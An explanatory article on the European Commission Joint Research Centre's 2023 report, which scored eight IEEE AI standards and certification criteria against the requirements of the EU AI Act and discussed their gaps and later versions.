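# The Joint Research Centre's 2023 analysis of IEEE standards against the EU AI Act

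## Why the Commission's research service examined IEEE standards

In January 2023 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science and knowledge service, published a technical report on eight documents from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). The IEEE is a professional association whose Standards Association writes technical standards for use worldwide. Ten JRC researchers, led by Josep Soler Garrido, compared each document with the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, to assess how much it would help a company that had to comply. The report, catalogued as JRC131155, is part of the work of AI Watch, a service the Commission launched in December 2018 to monitor AI in Europe.

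*AI Watch* (Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues, 2023) was mainly for the organisations that draft European standards. The AI Act was then still a proposal. The Commission had presented it in April 2021 and the member states had settled their position in December 2022, but negotiations with the European Parliament lay ahead. The Commission planned to request standards early in 2023, without waiting for the final text (the formal request came in May). The drafting organisations would then have four months to submit a work programme, and the JRC's analysis advised them on what to include.

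A disclaimer in the report's opening pages makes clear that it is not Commission policy. On the Commission's web page for the report, Soler Garrido and colleagues call their work "independent input" to standard-writers. The word "independent" needs a little care, since the JRC is part of the Commission and the researchers thanked colleagues in the department responsible for the AI Act for their teamwork. Still, the report was not binding, and standard-writers could ignore all of its recommendations.

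### What the law leaves to standards

EU product laws like the AI Act specify the results required and leave the methods to others. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, traces this practice to 1985, when the "New Approach" restricted legislation to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. The AI Act, for example, requires a provider (the company or body that develops an AI system and places it on the market) to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

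The duties that matter here concern high-risk AI systems, the class for which the Act sees serious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. Articles 8 to 15 set the requirements for the system itself, and Article 8 is simply the general duty to meet the others. In the final text that the Council of the European Union published in 2024, the rest come down to this:

- Article 9, risk management: the provider identifies the system's risks, reduces them until the remainder is acceptable, and keeps doing so throughout the system's life.
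- Article 10, data: the data for training, validation and testing must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and the provider must check them for harmful bias.
- Article 11, technical documentation: before the system goes on the market, the provider writes a file that lets authorities judge whether it complies, and keeps the file up to date.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system must be able to log events automatically over its lifetime.
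- Article 13, transparency: the organisation using the system must be able to interpret its output, and must receive clear instructions for use.
- Article 14, human oversight: people must be able to supervise the system while it runs, overrule its output and stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach a suitable level of all three and hold it.
- Article 17, quality management: the provider keeps written policies and procedures for everything from design checks to the reporting of serious incidents.

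Article 17 applies to the provider's organisation, while the other articles describe properties of the system or work done on it. The JRC's reviewers had only the proposal to work from, but its article numbers match these. The main change in wording is from "users" in the proposal to "deployers" in the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has since amended several of the articles, largely to reduce the burden on smaller firms. It also moved the rule on using sensitive personal data to detect bias from Article 10 to a new Article 4a, but the short versions above remain accurate after these amendments.

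A provider may work out its own way of meeting these duties or follow a harmonised standard. The process for creating a harmonised standard begins when the Commission sends a formal request to the European standards organisations, which draft and adopt the standard. The Commission then checks it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. From then on, Article 40 gives systems built to the standard a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume that they meet the requirements the standard covers. The Commission describes this as a shift in the burden of proof, because an authority that doubts a system has to show that it does not meet those requirements.

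A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity only with the requirements it covers. A provider that follows a standard on logging, for example, gains no presumption that it meets the Act's requirements on data quality. Each harmonised standard whose reference appears in the Official Journal will therefore carry an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act. The JRC's article-by-article comparison of IEEE standards was in effect an early, informal version of that matching.

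Harmonised standards can also change who checks a system. Under Article 43, if the provider of a biometric system has applied harmonised standards, it may assess the system itself or hire a notified body, an officially approved independent assessor. If no such standards exist, or the provider has applied only part of one, it must use a notified body unless the Commission's own specifications, described below, cover what is missing. For the other sensitive uses on the Act's list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, the provider assesses its own system whether or not it has applied harmonised standards.

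Article 41 gives the Commission a fallback. It may write its own "common specifications", with the same legal effect as harmonised standards, if the standards organisations refuse its request, miss the deadline, ignore the terms of the request or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. It may do so only if the Official Journal has not published a reference to a suitable harmonised standard and is unlikely to publish one within a reasonable period.

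### Who writes the standards

Under EU law, only CEN, CENELEC and ETSI can produce European standards. CEN covers most products and services, CENELEC covers electrical technology, and ETSI covers telecommunications. An IEEE standard therefore gives no presumption of conformity by itself, however closely it fits the AI Act. Its content must first be incorporated into a European standard. For AI, that would happen in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend its meetings and watch for departures from the law, but do not draft the standards.

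Much of the international work on AI standards takes place in SC 42, a joint subcommittee of ISO and IEC. These two bodies have an advantage over IEEE in Europe because they have standing agreements with their regional counterparts. The Vienna Agreement links ISO with CEN, and the Frankfurt Agreement links IEC with CENELEC. Under these agreements, a European committee can refer to an international standard or adopt the whole of it as a European one.

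In 2023, Soler Garrido and colleagues wrote that "similar arrangements are also possible" with IEEE, which implies that none of equal weight existed at the time. They found it encouraging that CEN, CENELEC, IEEE and other bodies had begun to work together on topics such as digital sovereignty through workshop agreements, which are a lighter kind of document than a standard. IEEE had also regained its category-A liaison with SC 42, a status that lets an outside organisation contribute to a committee's work.

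The most concrete way for an IEEE standard to enter European standardisation was through ISO and IEC, which were adopting one of the eight documents, IEEE 7000, a standard on handling ethical concerns during system design. Once it was adopted, European committees could take it up like any other ISO/IEC text. The other seven had no such route, so someone would have to negotiate an arrangement, or European drafters would have to work the useful parts into their own standards.

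### The 2021 survey and the texts it could not include

The JRC had looked at IEEE once before, when Nativi and De Nigris (2021) surveyed AI standards worldwide in *AI Watch*, soon after the Commission presented the AI Act. They expected the Act to pass no earlier than 2023 and quoted ISO's estimate that a standard takes about three years from first proposal to publication. That timeline gave the JRC good reason to find out which standards already existed.

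They collected nearly 140 specifications from ISO/IEC, ETSI, IEEE and ITU-T, the standards arm of the UN's telecommunications agency. They then cut the list to about 90, keeping documents that deal with the risks of AI, apply across sectors and give instructions rather than definitions. They used abstracts and catalogue data to match these 90 to the AI Act's requirements, and read only 22 in full, 16 from ISO/IEC and six from ETSI.

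For the full reading, the researchers divided the requirements into 24 parts and drew up a list of keywords for each requirement. A program searched the texts for these keywords, and experts judged whether the passages it found were relevant. A document's score on a requirement was the share of that requirement's parts for which the document had a relevant passage. For example, a document that covered five of the six parts on risk management scored 5/6, or 0.83. A separate "suitability" index combined these scores with the document's maturity, its type, its breadth of application and the means of checking compliance with it.

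The table sets the results of the full reading beside the number of IEEE documents that the survey listed from abstracts alone.

| Requirement | Texts with relevant passages, of 22 read in full | Best score | IEEE documents listed from abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 10 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Data | 15 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Technical documentation | 3 | 0.5 | 9 (together with record-keeping) |
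| Record-keeping | 2 | 0.5 | 9 (together with documentation) |
| Transparency | 11 | 1 | 16 |
| Human oversight | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Quality management | 12 | 1 | 3 |

Nativi and De Nigris named three points on which they found nothing in the IEEE standards: data governance for AI systems that do not learn from data, the rule that a product should have a single technical file, and the duty to consider whether children are likely to use a system. Coverage of record-keeping and technical documentation was generally thin. They doubted that documentation needed a standard, because an annex to the Act already spells out what the file must contain. The standards gave mostly broad guidance on human oversight, and the two researchers thought sector-specific standards might have to supply the detail.

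These scores deserve some caution. A relevant passage counted in full whether it was a passing remark or a detailed procedure, so the numbers measure how many topics a text touches and say little about how well it treats them. ISO/IEC 42001, on management systems for AI, came out with the highest overall score of the 22 and a perfect 1 on quality management. The European Commission has since judged that the goals and definitions of the published version do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and has asked for a new standard. (The 2021 survey used a draft.)

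The treatment of IEEE was weaker still. Nativi and De Nigris identified six "core" standards as the most relevant to the Act, all from ISO/IEC. IEEE documents were ineligible for this list because it was limited to texts the JRC could read in full, and the JRC did not have access to the complete IEEE documents.

Abstracts were a poor substitute for the full texts. Working from them, the survey listed no ISO/IEC documents under human oversight, but the full reading found seven with relevant content, three of which scored 1. The 2021 list put IEEE 7000 under documentation, transparency, human oversight and quality management, but not under risk management, where the 2023 reviewers, who had read the standard itself, thought it most useful.

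Nativi and De Nigris had promised a closer look at IEEE in a later edition. By the time it came, the case for it was stronger, because advisers within JTC 21 were applying a stricter test of what could support the Act. They set aside technical reports, which contain no requirements to comply with, and documents too immature to be ready in time. This left gaps that the 2021 survey had not counted. For example, ISO/IEC 24027 on bias, one of the survey's six core documents, was a technical report. Soler Garrido and colleagues most wanted mature standards on transparency, bias, human oversight and robustness, and IEEE had been working on several of these subjects for years.

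The researchers still needed access to the texts, which IEEE provided, and they thanked its Standards Association for making the report possible. They received five standards and three sets of certification criteria, dated from December 2019 to January 2022. Most were unfinished or not public, so few outsiders could have checked the JRC's reading against the originals at the time, and IEEE could still change the drafts before publication. Four of the eight documents date from before April 2021, when the Commission proposed the AI Act, so their writers could not have worked from its text. Soler Garrido and colleagues asked readers to treat any substantial match with the Act as a very good sign.

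## How eight IEEE documents were scored against the AI Act

Two JRC researchers read each document separately, using a common questionnaire that Soler Garrido and colleagues had designed to make the reviews more objective and easier to reproduce. The two then met, settled their differences and wrote a single review form with comments and scores. The published forms contain only the agreed result, so outsiders cannot tell how much the two researchers initially disagreed.

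Only three documents went on to a second round: IEEE 7000 on ethical design, P7001 on transparency and P7003 on bias. The selection favoured documents that looked most useful, especially those on subjects that other standards bodies had neglected. A different group of JRC experts compared them, without scoring, with the closest ISO/IEC standards, concentrating on those that European drafters were already considering for adoption.

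### The colours and the coverage score

In the first part of the questionnaire, the readers rated six general qualities:

- AI coverage: whether the document applies to AI as the Act defines it, or only to certain techniques.
- Domain generality: whether providers in any sector could use it.
- Maturity and detail: whether the text is finished and specific enough to work from.
- Compliance management: how easily a provider could show that it had followed the document, and how easily an assessor could check.
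- Gaps: which legal requirements, risks or stages of a system's life are missing.
- Fit: whether the document fills a hole that ISO/IEC and others had left.

The analysis marked each quality with a coloured symbol. A green circle meant a strong match with the needs of the AI Act, an orange square meant a partial match, and a red triangle meant a possible conflict that would need resolving before the document could be used to support the Act in Europe.

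For the second part, the readers noted which clauses of the IEEE document addressed each paragraph of the Act. They covered the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 that they expected the Commission to include in its request to standards bodies, plus Article 17 on quality management. They left out the need for standards on conformity assessment, the procedure for checking that a system complies. This put three of the eight documents at a disadvantage, because IEEE had written them for certifiers.

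Each document received a coverage score from 0 to 1 for each article. Soler Garrido and colleagues describe the score as roughly the product of breadth (how much of the article the document deals with) and depth (how much usable detail it provides). A score of 1 would mean full coverage at the ideal level of detail. Any score above 0 means at least some clauses would help a provider comply.

Multiplying two fractions gives a result lower than either. Suppose a standard covers three quarters of an article and gives three quarters of the detail a provider would want. Its score is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625, or 0.56 after rounding. A fairly good standard can therefore get a score that looks like a bare pass, and one that gets 0.5 on both measures scores only 0.25.

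The JRC did not publish the breadth and depth values behind any score. Of the report's 36 scores, 31 could be the product of two factors judged in quarters (0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1), which suggests that the scorers mostly worked this way. But the two factors cannot be recovered from their product. A score of 0.25 could come from a document with middling breadth and depth, or from one that covers the whole article in very little detail. The second document needs much more detail but no new topics, so the two cases call for different remedies.

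### The results

The table gives every score, with the best for each article in bold. A dash means the readers gave no score. The last three rows are the certification criteria, which IEEE calls ECPAIS.

| Document | Risk management (Art. 9) | Data (Art. 10) | Record-keeping (Art. 12) | Transparency (Art. 13) | Human oversight (Art. 14) | Accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity (Art. 15) | Quality management (Art. 17) |
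|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7000 (ethical design) | **0.56** | 0.25 | – | 0.33 | – | – | – |
| P7001 (transparency) | – | – | **0.75** | 0.22 | 0.38 | – | – |
| P7003 (bias) | **0.56** | **0.60** | – | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.12 | – |
| IEEE 7010 (well-being) | 0.38 | – | – | – | – | – | 0.12 |
| P2841 (deep learning) | 0.20 | – | – | – | – | **0.50** | 0.17 |
| ECPAIS accountability | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.25 | **0.56** | 0.25 | **0.38** |
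| ECPAIS transparency | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.38 | **0.38** | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| ECPAIS bias | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | – | **0.38** |

The highest score was 0.75 out of 1, for P7001 on record-keeping, and no document scored above 0.38 on transparency or quality management. P7001 has transparency in its title but scored only 0.22 on transparency, because Article 13 lists specific items to include in the instructions for use and P7001 is mostly about explaining how a system behaves.

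Article 11, on technical documentation, has no column because it has no score in any of the eight forms. The JRC did not explain why. The most likely reason is that the readers did not expect the Commission to request a standard on it. In its 2021 survey, the JRC had already doubted that one was necessary. In their comments, however, the readers thought that the evidence listed in the ECPAIS criteria fitted well with the technical file that the Act requires.

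Adding up the rows gives a misleading ranking. ECPAIS accountability would come first with 2.19, and IEEE 7000, one of the three documents the JRC recommended, would come sixth with 1.14. The certification criteria would rank high simply because they touch on almost every article.

The scores in a column also can't be added to measure combined coverage. IEEE 7000 and P7003 both scored 0.56 on risk management, but together they do not cover Article 9. IEEE 7000 deals with many kinds of ethical risk, mainly during early design, while P7003 covers a system's whole life but only for bias. Both largely omit risks other than bias that appear once a system is in use.

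A dash means that the readers gave no score, not that they gave a zero. They scored each document only on the requirements it mainly dealt with. IEEE 7000, for example, has no score for human oversight or robustness, although the readers noted that a provider who followed it might well end up with controls that help with both.

Standards on bias are also hard to score because the AI Act has no article on bias. Bias matters to data quality, risk management and most of the other requirements, so a bias standard gets a little credit in many columns. Such a standard could contain everything a provider needs to know about bias and still score low on human oversight, since much of Article 14 is about other things, such as being able to stop the system. Soler Garrido and colleagues warned readers about this and advised them not to rely on the scores alone.

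For four of the seven articles, the best score went to a document that the JRC did not single out, and the reasons are in the comments.

### IEEE 7010 and P2841

IEEE 7010, published in March 2020, is a method for assessing how a system affects human well-being. The provider chooses indicators, collects data on them through surveys and other means, and repeats the process from initial design to everyday use. The indicators include human rights, economic fairness, ecological health and access to employment.

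The repetition suits Article 9's continuous risk management, and the readers gave IEEE 7010 a score of 0.38 there. Their main objection was that its statistical indicators can reveal trends when many people adopt a technology but are poor at showing the risk of one product. If a recruitment tool wrongly rejected applicants with career gaps, for example, a survey of life satisfaction would hardly register the fault, and nobody could trace any change to that tool.

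IEEE 7010 contains nothing specific to AI and leaves the choice of indicators to the provider. A provider could therefore follow every step and still choose indicators that miss the harms the AI Act is meant to prevent. The reviewers wanted more guidance on choosing indicators and more direct methods of risk assessment.

The JRC analysis identified a use for IEEE 7010 after a product's release, when the provider must keep monitoring it. The document gives advice on surveys and focus groups, including how to reach people they tend to miss, and its open-ended questions might reveal harms that nobody had thought to test for. This contribution would be modest, as IEEE 7010 scored only 0.12 on quality management.

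P2841, a June 2021 text, is a framework for testing deep learning (machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers). Its indexes cover things that can make a model unreliable, such as faulty code, the training data, the hardware, or adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool the model). An appendix shows which indexes to use at each stage of development, depending on how serious a failure would be. The readers thought this appendix could be of practical use as it stood, and gave P2841 the best score of the eight on Article 15, 0.50.

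P2841 has a narrow scope, however. It is for evaluating a single model, whereas the Act applies to the whole system, and most high-risk products combine several pieces of software. It also concentrates on supervised classification, in which a model learns from labelled examples to sort things into categories. It leaves out regression (predicting a quantity), reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and systems that keep learning after release. Despite its focus on deep learning, it contains little specific to that technique, and most of its indexes would suit other kinds of machine learning equally well.

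P2841 also gives few methods. It says that adversarial examples need attention but doesn't explain how to test for them. The same is true of cybersecurity, setting a target level of reliability, and the backup or fail-safe mechanisms that Article 15 mentions. The reviewers concluded that systems assessed under P2841 might not all be equally robust.

ISO/IEC already had more technical documents on some of this, including the 24029 series on robustness and 4213 on measuring how well a model classifies. That overlap is probably why P2841 missed the second round, even though it had the best score on its main subject. Its other scores are low. It scored 0.20 on risk management because the readers found too little about repeating that work over a system's life, and 0.17 on quality management because they found that it covered data only briefly.

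### The ECPAIS certification criteria

IEEE completed the other three documents in December 2019 for its Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS). They are lists for certifiers, one each on accountability, transparency and bias. Each list has "drivers", which promote the quality in question, and "inhibitors", which undermine it. The accountability list, for example, has five drivers, including human oversight, and three inhibitors, including "rubber stamping". Each driver and inhibitor has requirements and the evidence an organisation can submit to show that it meets them, such as audit reports, meeting minutes or staff interviews.

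The accountability list has the highest score of any document on human oversight, 0.56. Its criteria call for evidence that the person in charge plays an active part and does not rely too heavily on the system, that the system has thresholds at which a human must step in, and that operators get early warning of problems. The accountability and bias lists share the highest score on quality management, 0.38, because they cover incident reporting and monitoring after release.

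Much of the rest was of little use for the AI Act. The readers judged that about half of the accountability criteria were repetitive, abstract, unspecific or did not apply to the Act's requirements. They also found too little on who is responsible for collecting data and checking its quality.

Only a small part of the transparency list was relevant, and some of it was out of date. The list had little or nothing on explainability, the field of showing why a model produced a given output. The readers thought this was understandable for a text from 2019.

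The bias list covers organisational matters better than technical ones. It is useful on staff training and on identifying the people a system affects, but superficial on training data, where a lot of bias begins. It also does not help an assessor choose a measure of bias or decide how much bias is too much. It scored 0.25 on data, compared with 0.60 for P7003.

The more serious problem is that the transparency list gives assessors few instructions on scoring evidence and uses terms such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "right mechanism", so the result could depend largely on who carries out the assessment. The readers made a similar complaint about accountability. The AI Act uses such words too, but standards fill in the detail, and no further document does this for a certifier's checklist.

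Even so, Soler Garrido and colleagues thought a selection from the three lists could become a basis for assessing high-risk systems. Someone would first have to align the selection with the European standards, most of which did not yet exist.

### CertifAIEd, the programme built on the criteria

The JRC also noted that IEEE might already be fixing some of these faults. IEEE had released a full certification programme, CertifAIEd, after the review, and Soler Garrido and colleagues suggested that a later study could examine its material. They wanted more objective evidence, clearer scoring, and a way to match the criteria to the system and to the provider's size and resources, some of which IEEE has since provided.

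IEEE (2022) published a specification for the accountability criteria with a default scale from 1 to 5. A score of 3, "meets baseline requirements", is usually enough to pass, though an especially risky item may need more. The specification also explains who has to meet each requirement and defines developer, integrator, operator, maintainer and regulator. The JRC had found the reasons for these roles unclear in the earlier version. The specification also adds three levels of assessment. A low-impact system has to meet the fewest requirements, and one likely to cause injury or other harm has to meet them all.

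The criteria are still vague. An organisation must show that its governance is "suitable and sufficient" and that its human review is "reasonable and proportionate", and the labels on the scale do not explain how an assessor should tell a 2 from a 3. The examples of evidence are more helpful. For human oversight, they include a protocol for human intervention and management sign-off on the system's intended use and risks. There is a second, more detailed level of criteria, but the specification contains only the first, so outsiders cannot judge whether the second is clearer. IEEE states that the specification is not an IEEE standard.

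More has changed in how assessors choose the criteria. IEEE Standards Association's *Inside the IEEE CertifAIEd™ Assessment Process* describes four phases:

1. Enquiry: the developer and assessors authorised by IEEE agree on what the system does, whom it may affect and what the assessment will include.
2. Ethical profiling: together they consider 26 values, such as dignity and fairness, and estimate how likely and how severe the effects on each would be. The assessors use this profile to decide which lists of criteria apply. There are now four, because IEEE has added one on privacy.
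3. Assessment: the developer gathers evidence for each criterion and compiles a "Case for Ethics", a document arguing that the system and its use are ethically sound.
4. Certification: an independent certifier reviews the case and comments on every criterion. If the product passes, it receives a certificate and a place in a public registry.

This answers the JRC's request to match the criteria to the system. IEEE Standards Association's *IEEE CertifAIEd™ Product Certification* acknowledges that smaller firms often lack the ethics expertise of large ones, but the product's risks determine the criteria, not the provider's size.

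IEEE Standards Association's *What is the IEEE CertifAIEd Assessment Licensing & Product Registry Program* describes a lighter option than full certification, which IEEE also offers in 2026. A trained assessor pays $999 a year for a licence to carry out basic reviews and use an "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo. The product's company pays $499 a year for a registry listing and can later upgrade to full certification for $2,999. IEEE states that the basic review does not meet the requirements of full certification, but buyers could easily confuse the two.

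IEEE Standards Association (2024) reported that the programme had 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries. It also announced a joint specification with the German electrotechnical association VDE and two French organisations, Positive AI and IRT SystemX. The specification grades a system on six principles instead of passing or failing it, and an IEEE working group, P8000, is to turn it into a standard. In October 2026, IEEE Standards Association's *Responsible AI for Children* (2026) promoted certification for children's AI products.

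IEEE says that CertifAIEd aligns closely with the AI Act, but its account of the assessment process does not match the criteria to the Act's articles, something the JRC did do for the 2019 lists. Like IEEE's standards, a CertifAIEd certificate gives no presumption of conformity.

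## What the three strongest standards covered and what they left out

Soler Garrido and colleagues recommended all three standards from the second round, IEEE 7000, P7001 and P7003, but listed gaps in each. They treated P7001 as a draft and the ISO/IEC edition of IEEE 7000 as forthcoming, although both had come out in 2022. P7003 followed in January 2025. European drafters now have finished versions of all three, but most of the gaps seem to remain.

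### IEEE 7000: from values to controls

IEEE 7000 is a procedure for finding out which values a new product could promote or harm, and for building the answer into its design. Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, explain how it works. Both belonged to the group that wrote the standard, and Spiekermann was its vice-chair. One of their examples is a system that tracks customers' locations inside a fashion shop for older people. In outline, the team building it would go through these steps:

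1. Collect values. The team and outside stakeholders answer three questions from moral philosophy: what good or harm would the system do if many people used it, how would it affect their character in the long run, and which principles does the team think society must keep? In the shop, the answers include helpfulness and privacy.
2. Break each value into qualities. Helpfulness might mean quick access to a sales assistant, and privacy might mean informed consent. The team then adds qualities from the law and from philosophy, because stakeholders rarely think of them all.
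3. Rank the values. Managers and stakeholder representatives do this together, and must take account of the law and existing ethical guidelines.
4. Write "ethical value requirements". One might be that customers can consent easily, after reading information that a layperson understands. Others concern the organisation. A help button is useless, for example, if the shop has too few staff to respond.
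5. Find threats and design controls. A threat to informed consent might be a long notice that everyone skips, and the control a short one on the first screen. For high-risk systems, the team also estimates how likely and how damaging each threat is, and records the risk that remains.

The team numbers each link in this chain and enters it in a "Value Register". An assessor can then start from a feature, such as the consent screen, and trace it back to the value behind it.

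The JRC liked IEEE 7000 largely for this traceability. Soler Garrido and colleagues found that the standard sets out the necessary evidence in detail, so checking compliance should be straightforward. They also valued its focus on a particular product in a particular setting, because the AI Act requires providers to judge risks in light of a system's intended purpose.

The JRC was less happy that the standard is neutral about values. It requires teams to give priority to legal requirements, but an assessor can confirm that a team followed every step without judging whether it chose the right values. A team designing a recruitment tool could hold all the meetings, fill in the whole register and still overlook discrimination against older applicants because nobody raised it. The JRC wanted any European version to give priority to health, safety and fundamental rights, and assessors to check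 that these had been given priority.

A student exercise that Spiekermann and Winkler describe shows that this concern is real. One group read a list of common values before analysing the shop's tracking system, and named privacy as the most important ethical issue. Another group, which skipped the list and talked to customers in the shop, named helpfulness instead and learned that these customers cared less about privacy if they got good service. Spiekermann and Winkler take this as a reason not to start from lists, and rely on the ranking step to bring privacy back up to the level the law requires, which works only if the people doing the ranking know the law well.

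The second gap is in the later stages of a system's life, which Article 9 also covers. The JRC wanted much fuller coverage of deployment, operation and monitoring, although Spiekermann and Winkler do describe using the Value Register after launch to record values that fail to materialise and start a new round of analysis.

Third, the standard offers little on risks specific to AI, such as those from training data or models whose workings nobody can inspect. ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) acknowledge part of this gap in their description of the standard, which says the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy.

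The JRC compared texts and did not test whether IEEE 7000 leads to better products. The case studies that Spiekermann and Winkler cite are encouraging, but they come from Spiekermann's own research group. In one, students found 54 possible harms to values and 63 possible benefits in a Viennese telemedicine platform. The method is also demanding. The technology chief of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, estimated that using it would change 80–85% of how one designs a system, though he said he would use it again. If a provider starts using the method after settling its business model, managers may be unwilling to change much.

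The closest ISO/IEC document, ISO/IEC 23894, is stronger on AI but falls short on almost everything else that matters here. It applies ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, to organisations that use or develop AI. Its annexes give a preliminary list of sources of AI risk and match risk management to the stages of a system's life. But Soler Garrido and colleagues, who read it in draft, found that it consists mostly of guidance, with little that an assessor could check.

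ISO/IEC 23894 is also about risks to the organisation, such as a lawsuit against a bank that uses credit scoring. Article 9 is about harm to people, such as an applicant the bank unfairly refuses. Such harm often creates a risk for the organisation too, but not when the people harmed never find out. Using both documents would still leave gaps, because neither explains in detail how to assess and reduce particular AI risks.

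The international edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022), came out in mid-November 2022, about two months before the JRC's report. ISO and IEC adopted it by a fast-track procedure. It reproduces the 2021 text that the JRC had reviewed, so it has the same coverage and omissions. Its two-page annex on control over AI systems is informative, which means that it contains no requirements.

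### P7001: levels of transparency

P7001 is meant to let an assessor test a system's transparency. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) describe the draft in *IEEE P7001*. Winfield chaired the group that wrote the draft. The standard distinguishes five groups of people who need to understand a system: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. The table gives simplified versions of two of these scales as they apply to robots.

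| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive guide or simulation | A log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions, with dates and times |
| 3 | A function that explains the robot's last action | A log that follows an existing standard and includes high-level decisions |
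| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" | A log that also gives the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

For investigators, each level includes the ones below it. For users it need not, so a manufacturer could provide a simulation without a manual.

A system complies with P7001 if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so a claim of compliance alone means very little. Winfield and colleagues want manufacturers to state a level for every group and to choose it according to the system's ethical risks. In one of their examples, a fictional company designing a hospital cleaning robot aims for level 3 for investigators rather than level 4, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. That choice is sensible for a cleaning robot, but a European standard based on P7001 would have to set minimum levels for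 high-risk systems rather than leave the choice entirely to providers.

P7001 scored so well on record-keeping because its scale for investigators lists what should go in the logs that Article 12 requires. Soler Garrido and colleagues knew of standards on log formats for software in general, but had found none on what an AI system should record, such as its decisions and internal states. IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* illustrates the need for such records with driverless cars, whose simple data recorders showed investigators what had gone wrong but not why. Level 4 of the scale would add the information about why.

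Winfield and colleagues note, however, that P7001 describes the recording device only in very general terms. Level 3 also depends on an existing logging standard, and in 2021 no such standard existed for robots in general.

The JRC found larger gaps in P7001. The standard scored low on transparency because it covers only some of the items that Article 13 requires in the instructions for use, such as the system's purpose and training data. It also has little on the control that Article 14 requires, and people who understand a system still need a way to switch it off. The JRC suggested that two ISO/IEC documents then in preparation, 12792 on transparency and 8200 on controllability, might help.

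The third gap is that some of the top levels required explanations that the methods of the time could not reliably give. The working group deliberately set levels that would push designers beyond current practice, and Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that several of the higher ones need techniques that were not ready for use. Soler Garrido and colleagues saw this as a reason for caution, because the Commission had asked for established, robust methods. They warned that an explanation might not reflect how the system had really reached its decision, that the same method could give different explanations of the same case, and that explanations could make people trust a system too much.

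P7001's test makes the problem worse because an assessor checks whether a feature is present, although the standard's definition of transparency requires information to be honest. If someone presses the "why did you do that?" button and gets a fluent answer, the feature is clearly present, but it is much harder to establish whether the answer is true. A legal standard that required such a button too early could fill the market with convincing but false explanations.

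The AI Act does not require every high-risk system to provide this kind of explanation. The JRC pointed to simpler aids, such as good documentation, a clear interface and a well-calibrated indication of confidence. It considered explanation methods more immediately useful to developers, who can use them to find faults and are better placed to understand the methods' limits.

The closest ISO/IEC document, TS 6254, is a catalogue of explanation methods. It complements P7001 well because it describes ways to provide the information that people should be able to get about a system under P7001. But the draft that the JRC read did not compare how mature or reliable the methods were, and according to the draft, it was unknown whether several of them gave explanations that were faithful to the system's reasoning. ISO/IEC (2025) published the finished specification in September 2025, but whether the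 methods are now reliable enough for the top levels of P7001 is still an open question that depends on experiments with each method and each kind of system.

The JRC reviewed an October 2021 draft of P7001. IEEE approved the final version, IEEE 7001-2021, on 8 December 2021 and published it on 4 March 2022 (IEEE, 2022). The two months between draft and approval left little time for major changes, so the published standard probably has much the same gaps. IEEE provides it free of charge, so anyone can check whether it does.

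### P7003: finding and documenting bias

In P7003, "bias" is not necessarily bad. IEEE's *The Bias Against Bias*, in which members of the working group explain their draft, gives the example of a shop that offers customers a credit card. The shop wants its algorithm to be biased against people who cannot repay, but not against men or women. The group's vice-chair, Christopher Clifton, says that removing all bias would mean making decisions at random.

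The group identifies three sources of bias:

- Developers, through the goals they choose. They might design a system for managing workers that maximises output and ignores health.
- The system itself, when it works less well for some people. Facial recognition, for instance, may make more errors with one ethnic group than another.
- Users, through the way they interpret the output. They may accept an answer without checking it because it fits what they already believe.

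A provider following the draft would identify everyone who might introduce bias or be affected by it. It would examine the data, including proxies, features that stand in for a protected characteristic (a postcode may reveal ethnicity, for example). It would plan tests for the settings in which people will use the system, and document its findings on the data, the algorithm, the stakeholders and the intended uses. It would also keep checking after release, since the population and the way people use the system change.

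Soler Garrido and colleagues thought IEEE's draft standard on bias was the most useful document for the Act's bias requirements. They especially liked its practical advice on data and its attention to organisational matters such as the team's skills. However, the version they reviewed was an early draft from January 2022, with some sections unfinished. They found that it gave too little help with deciding which bias measures and thresholds to use, which biases are justified, and whether a system is fit to go ahead.

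Whether a tool passes a fairness test can depend on the measure used. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 60 of the men and 30 of the women are qualified. A tool that selects exactly the qualified applicants makes no errors for either sex, so it passes a test of equal error rates. But it fails a test of equal selection rates, because it selects 60% of the men and 30% of the women. To pass that test, it would have to reject qualified men or accept unqualified women. A provider that is free to choose the measure can pick one that its product passes.

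ISO/IEC also had two documents on bias. TR 24027, the technical report from the 2021 survey, describes sources of bias and ways to measure it. It groups biases by where they arise (people, data or engineering), while P7003 groups them by mechanism, such as leaving something out or skewing it. The JRC found both approaches useful. TS 12791, on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, was little more than an outline.

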